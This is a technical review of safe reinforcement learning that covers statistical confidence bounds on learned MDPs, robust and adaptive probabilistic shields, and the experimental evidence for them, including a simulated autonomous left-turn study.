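The ends of a linearly updated interval move towards the observed frequency with each new batch of data. Suppose the interval for an unknown probability starts at [0, 1] with the weight of ten observations. After n trials with k occurrences, it runs from k/(n + 10) to (k + 10)/(n + 10). Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but random variation in the frequency shrinks only as 1/√n, so the interval eventually becomes too narrow to contain the true probability reliably. If that probability is 0.5, the interval after 10,000 trials is 0.001 wide and contains the true value only about 9 percent of the time. Meggendorfer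 and colleagues conclude that this kind of updating rules out a PAC guarantee.

Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals are valid when the number of samples is chosen in advance. They lose their guarantee if an engineer computes a shield after every batch and stops as soon as the worst-case risk is below p, because each new batch is another chance to get an interval that is too low. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that for some transition probabilities such an interval, recomputed after every sample, is certain to miss the true value at some point, however small δ is. They found this mistake in most earlier algorithms that alternate between sampling and solving an interval MDP, and say that it invalidates the correctness proofs.

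If the engineer plans ten checks, dividing δ by ten solves the problem and widens the Hoeffding intervals in the corridor by only 20 percent. With an unlimited number of checks, the shares of δ must have a finite sum. Halving the share each time is a poor choice because, with a check every 1,000 samples, the logarithm in Hoeffding's formula grows as fast as the number of samples, and the margin never falls below about 0.019. Shares proportional to 1/i² at the i-th check avoid this. Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which are intervals that are valid after every sample simultaneously. These sequences use the fact that successive estimates share most of their data, which greatly reduced the number of samples needed in the paper's experiments.

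### Why optimisation favours underestimated risks

Point estimates become more dangerous when a program uses them to choose a policy. Suppose a robot can take any of 100 routes, each with a true crash probability of 0.02, and an engineer has tested each route 100 times. The estimate for each route is correct on average, but each route has a 13 percent chance of showing no crashes, so about 13 routes will appear risk-free. An optimiser that minimises the estimated risk picks one of these and reports a failure probability of 0.

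The same selection occurs at every state of an MDP. Value iteration takes the minimum over actions, so it favours actions whose risk happens to be underestimated, and the resulting policy steers towards states where those actions are available. A shield computed from point estimates has the same bias because it blocks actions with overestimated risks and allows those with underestimated risks.

If each route had a separate 95 percent interval, about five of the 100 could exclude the true probability, and the optimiser would tend to choose a route whose interval is too low. With the union bound, each interval has τ = 0.0005, and a route with no crashes in 100 trials gets an upper bound of 0.08. The optimiser may still choose that route, but the reported bound is above the true risk of 0.02. If another route has 200 crashes in 10,000 trials, its upper bound is about 0.025, so a robust optimiser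 prefers it to the route with only 100 trials, even though that route had no crashes.

If a set of models contains the true model, the worst-case risk over the set bounds the true risk of every policy, including any that the optimiser selects after seeing the data. The engineer could instead test the selected policy on fresh data to avoid selection bias, but would need a new test for every later policy.

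### No failures in n trials

Engineers often have a record with no failures at all. If the true crash probability is q, the chance of n crash-free trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which this chance is 5 percent, so

$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After n trials without a crash, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the crash probability is about 3/n, or 1 percent for 300 trials. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n. For one-sided bounds on 1,000 transitions with an overall confidence of 95 percent, each bound is about 9.9/n.

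The next table applies both methods to a horizon of 50 steps. The margin rule requires the error per step to stay below p/50, since otherwise Hε uses up the whole risk threshold. The sample sizes are for a single transition at 95 percent confidence:

| Risk threshold, p | Limit on error per step | Samples needed by Hoeffding | Samples needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 1.8 million | 3,000 |
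| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 46 million | 15,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000002 | 4.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 million |

At ten samples per second, collecting the samples in the last row would take about 1,460 years with Hoeffding's inequality and 42 hours with the zero-count bound. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to 1/√n, so an error limit 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times as many for the zero-count bound.

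The smaller figure is enough if every action in every state has a crash probability below 0.000002, because the risk over 50 steps is then below 0.0001, whatever the other transition probabilities are. If some states are dangerous, such as the icy slope, the engineer also needs a similarly small bound on the probability of each transition into them. A model with 1,000 state-action pairs would need about five million failure-free samples of each pair, or 16 years of testing at ten samples per second.

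The tests must also produce no crashes. If the true crash probability is 0.000001, half the limit, 1.5 million trials have only a 22 percent chance of passing without a crash. A single crash raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineer then needs 2.4 million trials in total. The action would have to be 20 times safer than the limit to have an 86 percent chance of passing the original test.

### The confidence level and the risk threshold

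In a result with p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the risk threshold p bounds the probability that the agent fails, provided that the learned set contains the true model. The confidence parameter δ bounds the probability that sampling produces a set without the true model. The chance that the guarantee doesn't apply can thus be as high as 5 percent, which is 500 times the risk it certifies. Before any data are collected, the only bound on the failure probability of a future run is therefore δ + p, or 5.01 percent.

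The two probabilities also have different consequences when many robots use the same model. If the set is valid, 10,000 runs will produce at most one failure on average. If it is invalid, the same error affects every run, so adding robots does not average it out.

The required number of samples grows slowly as δ shrinks. In the zero-count calculation, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the number of samples from 1.5 million to 4.6 million and lowers the combined bound to 0.0002. Reducing p by the same factor of 500 would require 500 times as many samples. There is therefore little reason to combine a very small risk threshold with the customary 95 percent confidence.

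### Transitions that never appear in the data

The bound 3/n is never zero, so no amount of data can prove that a transition is impossible. This may not matter for a requirement with a finite horizon, because the engineer can keep every unseen transition in the model with a small upper bound on its probability. But without a horizon, even a tiny upper bound on the probability of rolling into traffic gives the parked robot a worst-case failure probability of 1.

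Researchers therefore add one of two assumptions. In the first, sometimes called the grey-box setting, the engineer knows which transitions exist and estimates only their probabilities. In the second, the engineer assumes that every transition that exists has at least some minimum probability, p_min. If p_min is 0.01 and a particular transition does not appear in 299 samples, the engineer can rule it out with 95 percent confidence.

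*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the second assumption to all next states of an action together, by adding up the lower bounds of the transitions that have occurred. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, which is too little for another transition. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the same test but print p_min where the condition should be 1 − p_min. As printed, with p_min = 0.01, the list of next states would count as complete as soon as one of them had a lower bound above 0.01.

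The value of p_min has to come from outside the data, and a wrong value can lead to a false safety guarantee. Suppose the parked robot rolls into traffic with probability one in a million per step, but the engineer assumes that p_min is 0.001. After 3,000 uneventful steps, the method treats rolling away as impossible and computes the probability of ever failing as 0, when it is actually 1. The robot has a 99.7 percent chance of staying parked for all 3,000 steps, so the engineer would almost never discover the mistake from the data.

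*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) makes the same assumption less visibly. It assumes a known transition graph and never lets the lower end of an interval fall below a small positive number ξ. If a real transition has a probability below ξ, its interval excludes the true probability regardless of the sample size.

### What an agent can learn without a horizon

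Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable for objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic with the operators F, G and U. An objective is PAC-learnable if some algorithm returns a nearly optimal policy with any desired confidence, after a number of samples that depends only on the precision, the confidence and the size of the model. They show that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if its truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, so "no crash within 50 steps" is learnable but "never crash" is not.

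The proof uses pairs of MDPs that are hard to tell apart. In the simplest pair, an agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to a target with probability q, the other leads to a trap with probability q, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two MDPs differ only in which action leads to the target. An agent that always picks the right action reaches the target with probability 1, and one that always picks the wrong action ends in the trap with probability 1.

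To tell the two MDPs apart, the agent must see the starting state's rare transition at least once. The probability of seeing it in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With a million samples and q equal to one in a billion, this is at most 0.1 percent, so in at least 99.9 percent of cases the agent can only guess. For any N, a small enough q causes this problem. The result holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state, so a simulator that can start anywhere doesn't help.

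The theorem rules out any guarantee, made without knowledge of q, that a given amount of data will produce a good policy. Interval bounds remain valid. In this example, an analysis that keeps the unseen transitions would correctly bound the probability of falling into the trap between 0 and 1.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. It presents an algorithm that computes PAC lower and upper bounds on the maximum probability of ever reaching a target, using only samples and assuming nothing about the structure of the MDP. The algorithm stores a few numbers for each state and action instead of estimating individual transition probabilities, and it updates its bounds after averaging over many sampled next states. If a run stays in one region for long enough, the algorithm concludes that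 the agent can probably remain there forever.

The results are compatible because, as Kueffner and colleagues point out, the algorithm needs a lower bound on the transition probabilities and upper bounds on the numbers of states and actions. In the pair of MDPs, a lower bound on q would tell the agent how many samples to take. Brázdil and colleagues say their main contribution is to prove that such bounds are possible, and they leave rare events to future work. Kueffner and colleagues call the number of samples the algorithm needs astronomical even on toy examples, so it would be little use for certifying a small failure probability.

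Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, drop the requirement that the agent know p_min. Their algorithm instead uses a guess that shrinks in stages. In stage k it assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets both the allowed error and the allowed chance of a wrong result to 1/2ᵏ. The guess eventually falls below the true p_min, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. The allowed error also eventually falls below the gap between the best policy and the second best, so a policy within that error of the best must be optimal. Because the allowed chances of a wrong result add up to a finite number, with probability 1 only finitely many stages go wrong, and after some stage the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

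This is stronger than a proof that the policies approach the optimum, and Palasamudram and colleagues extend it to all of LTL through a known reduction to reachability. The guarantee is still consistent with the negative result, because the agent never learns which stage it has to wait for. In the corridor, where the smallest probability is 0.02 and the two policies differ by 0.06, the guarantee starts at stage 6. Someone who knew only the size of the model and the denominators of its probabilities would have to use the paper's general bound on the gap, which gives stage 86. If p_min were one in a million, the guarantee would start no earlier than stage 20, and the output of stage 10 would not show that it was too early. On the paper's benchmarks, optimal policies usually appeared by the second stage, but recognising them as optimal requires knowing the true values. The algorithm therefore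 has a good prospect of eventually finding the safest policy, but it provides no certificate for a safety case at the time of deployment.

### Independence, drift and thin coverage

All of these intervals treat the samples of an action as independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the true system is an MDP, this holds even for samples from long runs, because each next state depends only on the current state and action. The assumption fails when the model omits a state variable. Suppose a robot takes 1.5 million steps over 100 days without crashing, but would crash on a wet floor, and the floor stays either wet or dry for a whole day. The record contains only 100 independent observations of the floor, so the upper bound on the share of wet days is 3/100, or 3 percent.

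In recorded runs, the number of samples is often random too. In the corridor, the robot repeats the slow action only if the previous attempt left it where it was, so the sample size depends on the outcomes. A confidence interval for a fixed number of samples is not strictly valid here, but a confidence sequence is, because it holds for all sample sizes simultaneously.

The true probabilities can also change during or after data collection. A robot that performs an action 1,000 times a day needs about four years to collect 1.5 million samples, and its tyres and brakes will wear in that time. Using only recent data reduces the effect of wear on the estimate but also reduces n. If the engineer can bound the change in total variation distance, the bound can be included in ε like any other error, but an error budget of 0.000002 per step leaves almost no room for it.

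In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed and was produced by another policy, called the baseline. Some actions may occur rarely or never in it. With 20 samples, Hoeffding's margin at 95 percent confidence is 0.30 for a single transition, and an action that never occurs has the interval [0, 1] for every possible next state. Galesloot and colleagues say that a tight guarantee of improvement over the baseline requires a prohibitively large amount of data. A common alternative is to copy the baseline's behaviour wherever an action occurs fewer than a chosen number of times. This is only as safe as the baseline, so Galesloot and colleagues add a shield computed from the worst case of a learned interval MDP. The shield evaluates each state separately and disregards risks already taken, so risk can accumulate over a run even if the interval MDP is valid.

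A careful baseline policy avoids dangerous states, so it collects the fewest samples where they matter most. The worst-case analysis then has to allow for almost any transition from those states. The overall bound can still be low if the data show that the new policy rarely reaches them, but a policy that takes a different route from the baseline soon reaches states where the intervals are wide.

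## Experiments on benchmarks whose true probabilities are known

Researchers use artificial MDPs to measure how often a shield fails without a proof that its learned model gives a valid bound, and how much reward is lost by using such a bound. The proof alone does not show either. The researchers choose the transition probabilities and give the learning method only samples. They then compute the resulting policy's failure probability from the true probabilities, or estimate it from many simulated runs, and compare it with the risk threshold.

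For example, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 should not let the corridor robot always go fast, because the fast action crashes with probability 0.10. A shield that treats observed frequencies as exact allows it anyway 35 percent of the time with 10 samples of the action, about 6 percent of the time with 100, and almost never with 1,000.

### Point estimates against robust shields

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, makes this comparison on two variants of each of three environments, Media Streaming, Color Bomb Gridworld and Pacman. The experiments use four shields. The first is the budget shield from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computed from the true probabilities, and the second applies the same method to observed frequencies. The other two are robust shields with an overall confidence of 95 percent. One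 is given the correct transition graph, and the other is given the smallest transition probability and has to learn the graph. The learned models use between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state.

The shield based on point estimates frequently missed the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. It often earned a high reward even when it missed the threshold, for example in Pacman, so someone judging by reward alone would have preferred it. The robust shields met the threshold at every sample size for which they could be built.

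In the slippery variant of Pacman, robust shields could not be built from the smallest samples because the uncertainty sets were so wide that no policy met the threshold in the worst case. In the corridor, the slow action has a true failure probability of 0.04, so a threshold of 0.05 is achievable. With the Clopper–Pearson intervals used earlier, and observed frequencies equal to the true probabilities, the worst case falls to 0.05 only after about 7,700 samples of the action. A threshold of 0.045 takes about 28,000 samples, more than the largest sample in these experiments. The closer the threshold is to the lowest achievable risk, the more data a robust shield needs. The shield that learns the transition graph also needs enough samples to rule out further transitions.

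With small samples, the robust shields that existed were cautious. They earned less reward than the shield that used the true probabilities, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that safety was well above the requirement. As the samples grew, the reward rose towards that of the shield that used the true probabilities.

### What 15 episodes can resolve

The safety figures in this comparison are estimates from 45 episodes per configuration. For each of three random seeds, the experimenters ran 15 evaluation episodes and counted how many satisfied the requirement, then averaged the results across seeds.

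Forty-five episodes are enough to expose a bad shield, but not to confirm that a good one meets a strict threshold. A policy that fails 30 percent of the time has practically no chance of getting through all 45 without a failure. With a threshold of 5 percent, up to two failures in 45 episodes look acceptable. A policy with a true failure probability of 10 percent, twice the limit, would still pass 16 percent of the time, and a safe policy with a failure probability of 4 percent would appear to break the threshold 27 percent of the time. Even if all 45 episodes succeed, the 95 percent upper bound on the average failure probability is 6.4 percent, which is still above the threshold.

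The evidence against point estimates is therefore stronger than the evidence for the robust shields, which are supported mainly by the proof. The confidence level is even harder to test. A 95 percent guarantee allows one dataset in 20 to produce an invalid model, and checking this would take hundreds of datasets. Even if half of all datasets produced invalid models, three datasets would all produce valid ones one time in eight. More episodes would have been easy to run, since the environments are simulated. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error for a 5 percent failure probability is about 0.2 percentage points.

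The same difficulty affects the small tasks on which Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG. RECREG has three modes: one uses the true transition probabilities, one estimates them from data, and one learns the failure probability directly without a transition model. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the results match their theory and that comparable methods could not reliably enforce the safety requirement while maximising task performance. In the media-streaming task, RECREG's measured safety fell slightly short of the requirement. Errors in the transition model cannot explain this, because the probabilities were known. The shortfall is as large as the reported spread, so it may be noise. It could also be real, since RECREG's thresholds do not count the risk incurred while the backup policy is acting.

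### Shields that change during training

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect their samples before training, using a simulator where they can try any action in any state. An agent in a real environment has to visit a state to learn about it, and may fail on the way. Adaptive shields are meant for this situation, and *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes an early version. The agent explores, a program learns an MDP of the safety-relevant behaviour from the recorded runs, and the process repeats with a shield computed from that MDP.

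*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Brorholt and colleagues, tests a more recent version on five environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. The agent knows the transition graph but not the probabilities, and always starts in the same state. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates the model and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if the probability of failing within the next 100 steps can be kept to at most 0.05 in the worst case over the learned intervals. If no action meets this limit, the fallback rule allows every action whose failure probability is within 0.01 of the safest action's.

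Brorholt and colleagues repeated each configuration 100 times and used PRISM to calculate each final policy's failure probability on the true MDP. Unlike those of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, these figures have no sampling error from evaluation episodes. However, they are averages over the 100 policies, so an average of 4 percent does not mean every policy met the 5 percent threshold.

The most surprising result comes from the aircraft environment, where the agent must keep a minimum vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The agent's own aircraft sometimes fails to follow an instruction. Under the default robust shield, the final policies failed with an average probability of 8.3 percent. They also earned slightly more reward than policies trained behind a shield with the true probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this difference to slightly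 riskier behaviour.

Their explanation is that the agent finds an imperfect route early in training and uses it often. The intervals along this route become narrow, while those elsewhere remain wide, so the known route is the safest in the worst case. The shield then keeps the agent on it, even if another route is actually safer.

Suppose one manoeuvre has a true risk of 0.08 and an interval from 0.07 to 0.10, and a rarely tried one has a true risk of 0.03 and an interval from 0.01 to 0.60. Neither worst case is below 0.05, so the fallback rule applies and allows only the first manoeuvre. A shield that used the lower ends of the intervals would instead block the first manoeuvre, at 0.07, and allow the second, at 0.01. Brorholt and colleagues call this an optimistic shield. It lets the agent try an unfamiliar action until the data show that it is dangerous.

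Both intervals in the example contain the true risk, so the aircraft result does not contradict the containment argument. The worst-case bound of 0.10 on the first manoeuvre is correct but exceeds the threshold, and the fallback rule lets the agent continue anyway. In the experiments, the aircraft shield relied mostly on the fallback. The default intervals also lack a finite-sample guarantee, because the program updates them linearly. When the data are insufficient, the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cannot be constructed, while an adaptive shield lets the agent act without meeting the threshold.

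The agent also takes a random action 5 percent of the time during training, and the shield does not restrict these actions. A 20-step aircraft episode has a 64 percent chance of including at least one such action. Even so, in most environments the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities. Training without a shield was generally less safe, especially in the crossroads and gravity environments, although the agent received a large penalty for each violation.

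### How far ahead the shield looks

In crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows one of them for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other pays more but can end in an unsafe state. In gravity, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, and the probability of being dragged towards the well grows as it gets closer. Brorholt and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the shield computes the risk:

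| Lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: failure probability | Gravity: reward | Gravity: failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The abrupt change in crossroads suggests that the danger lies more than 75 steps beyond the junction. If the same total risk were spread evenly over the road, a 12-step lookahead would give a risk of about 6 percent and the shield would block the road, but the measured failure probability at 12 steps was still 40.1 percent. By the time the danger is within range of a short lookahead, the agent is on the wrong road and has no safe alternative. The error is in the requirement rather than the model, because the risk over the next 75 steps really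 is low.

In the gravity benchmark, the failure probability falls gradually as the lookahead grows. This may be partly because the shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken. A longer lookahead counts more of the risk in advance, but it also makes the shield more restrictive. With a lookahead of 200 steps, the agent earned a small fraction of the reward it earned with 6.

Aircraft episodes end after 20 steps, so a longer lookahead adds nothing. The failure probability was 8.2 or 8.3 percent at every setting, so a short lookahead does not explain the aircraft result.

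### What caution costs

Comparing a learned shield with one that uses the true probabilities separates two sources of lost reward. Some is lost because safe behaviour earns less, and some because the learned shield has to allow for errors in its model. In the gravity environment, an agent without a shield earned a reward of 30.35 and failed with probability 99.2 percent. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the reward was 19.86 and the failure probability was 4.5 percent. With the default adaptive shield, which learns the probabilities, the reward was about 8.3 and the failure probability was about 4 percent. The agent with the learned shield therefore earned less than half the reward for almost the same level of safety. This result comes from one environment and one training budget, and the gap could shrink with more data.

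Much of the loss comes from actions the agent cannot try often enough. An action may have a safe outcome and an unsafe one that is too rare to appear in the data. The default interval for the unsafe outcome's probability starts at [0, 1] with the weight of ten observations, so its upper end is 10/(n + 10) after n trials and takes 190 trials to fall to 0.05. If the shield blocks the action until then, the trials can come only from the 5 percent of steps that are random. With four actions, 190 trials take about 15,000 visits to the state. If a δ of 0.1 covered 3,000 transitions, Hoeffding intervals would need more than 2,000 trials, or over 160,000 visits.

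When Brorholt and colleagues applied the shield to the random steps as well, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. This did not affect the reward in some environments, because the first route was good enough, but it prevented the agent from finding better routes in gravity and in antlion, where an ant has to get past a stationary predator. Finding better routes in such environments therefore requires allowing some actions outside the shield, which adds risk during training.

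Point estimates can also make a shield too cautious. One estimator in the study adds nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome to the data. For an action with two outcomes, the estimated failure probability therefore starts at 50 percent and takes 162 trials without a failure to fall to 5 percent. In antlion, an agent using this estimator rarely left the area around its starting position, while both robust interval estimators found the goal. The fallback rule may explain the difference. With no data, the intervals give every action that might lead to the predator almost the same very high worst-case risk, so the rule allows nearly all of them. The imaginary observations make some actions look safer than others even before any data is collected, and the rule allows only those.

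Updating the shield more often does not reliably help. Each entry below gives the average reward and failure probability of the final policies:

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94, 12.9% | −10.74, 9.7% | −2.32, 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.27, 4.5% | 8.27, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.72, 7.0% | 6.06, 4.0% | 12.92, 8.2% |

In antlion, frequent updates made the agent both less safe and less successful. In aircraft, the failure probability fell as updates became rarer, which fits the explanation that an early shield can trap the agent on a poor route. In gravity, by contrast, waiting 2,000 episodes to update increased the reward but took the failure probability above the threshold. Brorholt and colleagues found no single update interval that suited every environment.

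A new shield also changes which actions the agent can take, so the agent must adapt. The first update temporarily lowered the reward in antlion, gravity and sinkholes (a grid with several goals and holes to avoid). It also improved the model the most, measured by the total variation distance from the true probabilities, averaged over all states. Later data came mainly from states the agent already visited often, so they hardly changed this average. The remaining error may not matter for a policy that avoids the poorly known states, but it can keep the agent from discovering a better policy that visits them.

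Reward is an indirect measure of a shield's caution, because a shield can block many actions the agent would never have chosen. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* therefore also reports the share of actions that each shield allows. The two measures can rank shields differently, since blocking one action on the only route to a goal may reduce reward more than blocking hundreds elsewhere.

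### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the agent cannot try a blocked action, so every gap in the data remains. Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield on four benchmarks in this setting. They ran a standard method for improving on the baseline policy with and without the shield. They repeated the experiments 1,000 times and looked at the average result and the worst 1 percent of runs.

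The worst runs matter because an unlucky dataset can produce a bad policy that does not show up in the average. If 10 of 1,000 datasets lead to a policy that always fails and the rest lead to one that never fails, the average failure probability is only 1 percent. An engineer with only one dataset cannot tell whether it is one of the 10.

In most cases, the shield prevented the method from producing unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance. The advantage was greatest when there was little data. The restriction was conservative, but it usually increased the reward. One likely reason is that the standard method optimises point estimates, and a worst-case shield removes many of the actions whose risks they understate. If failures also reduce the reward, avoiding them improves both safety and performance.

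In the online experiments on the gravity benchmark, an agent could earn a high reward while failing almost every time, so any effective shield had to reduce its reward. Whether caution reduces reward depends on how strongly the reward already punishes failure and how badly the agent would do without a shield.

The offline shield's guarantee does not account for past risk, so the good results on four benchmarks show only that the accumulated risk was usually tolerable on those tasks. In a longer task with many small risks, the total could still exceed the threshold.

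### What a small MDP leaves out

In all of these tests, the true system is a finite MDP, and the learner has the correct set of states. The Markov property holds, the transition probabilities never change, and in most of the experiments the learner also starts with the correct transition graph. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues withhold the graph, they supply the smallest transition probability instead. The benchmarks therefore mainly test the effects of too few samples.

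Benchmarks with known probabilities also make sampling easy. A grid with 400 states and four actions needs 32 million samples to try every action 20,000 times in each state. A computer can generate these quickly, but a robot that takes ten steps per second would need 37 days, even if it could start each step in any state. Brorholt and colleagues do not need arbitrary starting states, but their agents learn much less about the states they rarely reach.

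Experimenters could add several of the missing difficulties to a benchmark and still know the correct answer. They could supply a value of p_min that is too high, change the probabilities after training, or hide a state variable from the learner. In the corridor, suppose the slow action crashes with probability 0.01 on a dry floor and 0.11 on a wet one, and leaves the robot in place half the time on either. The model has no variable for the floor, and all 20,000 samples come from dry days. The worst-case failure probability over the learned intervals is then about 0.024, so a robust shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows the slow action. On a wet day, the true failure probability is 0.22. More samples from dry days would only bring the computed bound closer to 0.02, the failure probability on a dry floor.

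## Studies in simulators and on physical systems

Unlike benchmark MDPs, driving simulators, video games and robots usually don't come with a list of transition probabilities. Researchers therefore have to write or learn a model, check the agent on it, and then count failures in the simulator or the laboratory. These counts can reveal an error in the model only if the test doesn't share that error.

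### A left turn with a risk threshold of 0.0001

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights while another car and a pedestrian might cross its path. They noted that the model must be conservative for the result to hold in the real world, and proposed using a stricter threshold to compensate for discretisation. Later work made both ideas precise.

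The agent's car can brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate. It must reach its goal without a collision (¬collision U goal) with a probability above 0.9999, which is a risk threshold of 0.0001. For value iteration, Bouton and colleagues discretize positions in steps of 2 metres and speeds in steps of 2 m/s for cars and 1 m/s for pedestrians. They interpolate between grid points, so the resulting success probabilities are estimates rather than bounds. The agent may take an action if the best achievable success probability afterwards exceeds 0.9999. If no action meets this condition, the car follows the safest policy.

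They compared four policies in 10,000 simulated runs. "Safe random" picks any permitted action at random, and "safe RL" learns to cross quickly using only permitted actions. The rule-based policy resembles the one that drives the other car.

| Policy | Pedestrian: collisions, steps | Car: collisions, steps | Both: collisions, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe random | 0.00%, 77.1 | 0.00%, 76.3 | 0.00%, 87.3 |
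| Rule-based | 0.05%, 41.8 | 2.18%, 26.6 | 3.62%, 42.1 |
| Ordinary RL | 0.63%, 22.7 | 0.20%, 14.8 | 0.96%, 22.2 |
| Safe RL | 0.00%, 17.2 | 0.00%, 22.4 | 0.00%, 28.5 |

The two policies that used the filter never collided, and safe RL had no collisions during training either. Safe RL needed about six more steps than ordinary RL when both hazards were present. Bouton and colleagues could not get the same combination of speed and safety from ordinary RL by changing its rewards. With the largest collision penalty they tried, the car stayed at its starting position.

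Standing still also violates the requirement, but the filter alone does not prevent it. Waiting one more step hardly changes the best achievable success probability, so the filter can permit waiting repeatedly. Safe RL crossed the intersection because its reward favored crossing.

### Heavy traffic and polite drivers

Several assumptions in the traffic model are pessimistic. When the other car or the pedestrian is absent, it appears at the next step with probability 0.7, far more often than on most streets. The pedestrian's speed, between 0 and 2 m/s, and the other car's acceleration both vary randomly. When both the car and the pedestrian were present, the rule-based policy collided in about one of every 28 turns, a rate far higher than at real intersections.

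Other assumptions are optimistic. The other driver always yields to a crossing pedestrian and gives priority to other vehicles when turning left. New cars arrive at no more than 8 m/s (about 29 km/h). Pedestrians use the crosswalks, and there is never more than one car and one pedestrian to avoid. The agent has exact information about the route everyone will take. Its sensors miss nothing, and its brakes always deliver the deceleration it commands.

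Overestimating how often cars appear does not make up for optimistic assumptions about how they behave. Suppose one driver in 1,000 ignores the right of way, and one in ten of these encounters ends in a collision. This adds a risk of 0.0001, which is the entire threshold. The model gives such drivers zero probability, so its estimate leaves out this risk no matter how many cars it includes.

The high arrival rate may not be pessimistic in every situation. It raises the risk for an agent about to enter an empty intersection, because a car is more likely to appear at the next step. But it also makes the car more likely to appear early in the run, when the agent can see it in time, and the model contains no second car that could appear later. A lower rate could therefore be worse for some policies, so a conservative model would need a range of rates.

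### What 10,000 runs without a collision support

Bouton and colleagues never estimate the interpolation error, so it is unclear how much stricter their threshold should have been. With positions 2 metres apart and a run of 22 steps, the general bound guarantees an error below 0.0001 only if the failure probability changes by less than 0.0000045 per metre. Near the braking limit, the probability changes much faster. A car travelling at 8 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 8 metres to stop, so its risk of hitting a stationary obstacle jumps from 0 to 1 when the obstacle is closer than that.

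A strict threshold offers some protection here. If the nearest grid points are 7 and 9 metres from the obstacle, interpolation gives a car at 7.9 metres a risk of 0.55 instead of 1. Despite this large error, the filter still blocks the action because 0.55 is far above the threshold of 0.0001. Interpolation is dangerous when every surrounding grid point looks safe but the position between them is not.

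A joint model of the scenario with both hazards would have about 23 million states, compared with 162,000 for the two cars alone, so Bouton and colleagues solved the car and pedestrian problems separately and permitted only actions that pass both checks. But an action can pass the two checks for incompatible reasons. Entering the intersection may be safe with respect to the other car because the agent can accelerate out of its way, and safe with respect to the pedestrian because the agent can stop before the crosswalk, but the agent cannot do both. When no action passes both checks, the car brakes hard. Bouton and colleagues say this is always safe in this scenario but do not prove it. Even if one continuation avoids both hazards, the two risks can add up to 0.0002.

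Risk can also accumulate over a run, because each permitted action can increase the probability of failure by as much as 0.0001. In the scenario with only a car, safe RL took 22.4 steps on average, so the filter guarantees only that the failure probability is at most about 0.22 percent plus the risk at the start. For the random policy, the corresponding figure is about 0.76 percent.

The risk did not accumulate to this extent in the simulations. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 runs without a collision give a 95 percent upper bound of 0.0003 on the collision probability, and a bound of 0.0001 would require about 30,000. A policy with a true collision probability of 0.0002 would still complete 10,000 runs without a collision 14 percent of the time. If each of the six zeros in the table comes from 10,000 runs, together they give an upper bound of 0.00005 on the average risk, but the risk in one of the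 six cases could still be above the threshold. Bouton and colleagues expect that collisions may occur in a longer test.

The simulated car and pedestrian also follow the behavioural rules in the checker's model. The runs are therefore a reasonable test of the interpolation, the combined action sets and the accumulation of risk, but they provide no evidence about drivers who do not yield.

### Shields inside learned world models

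Engineers can rarely write a traffic model by hand for an agent that sees only images, but a neural network called a world model can learn the dynamics instead. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, compresses the current image and the history before it into a set of numbers called a latent state. It then learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends.

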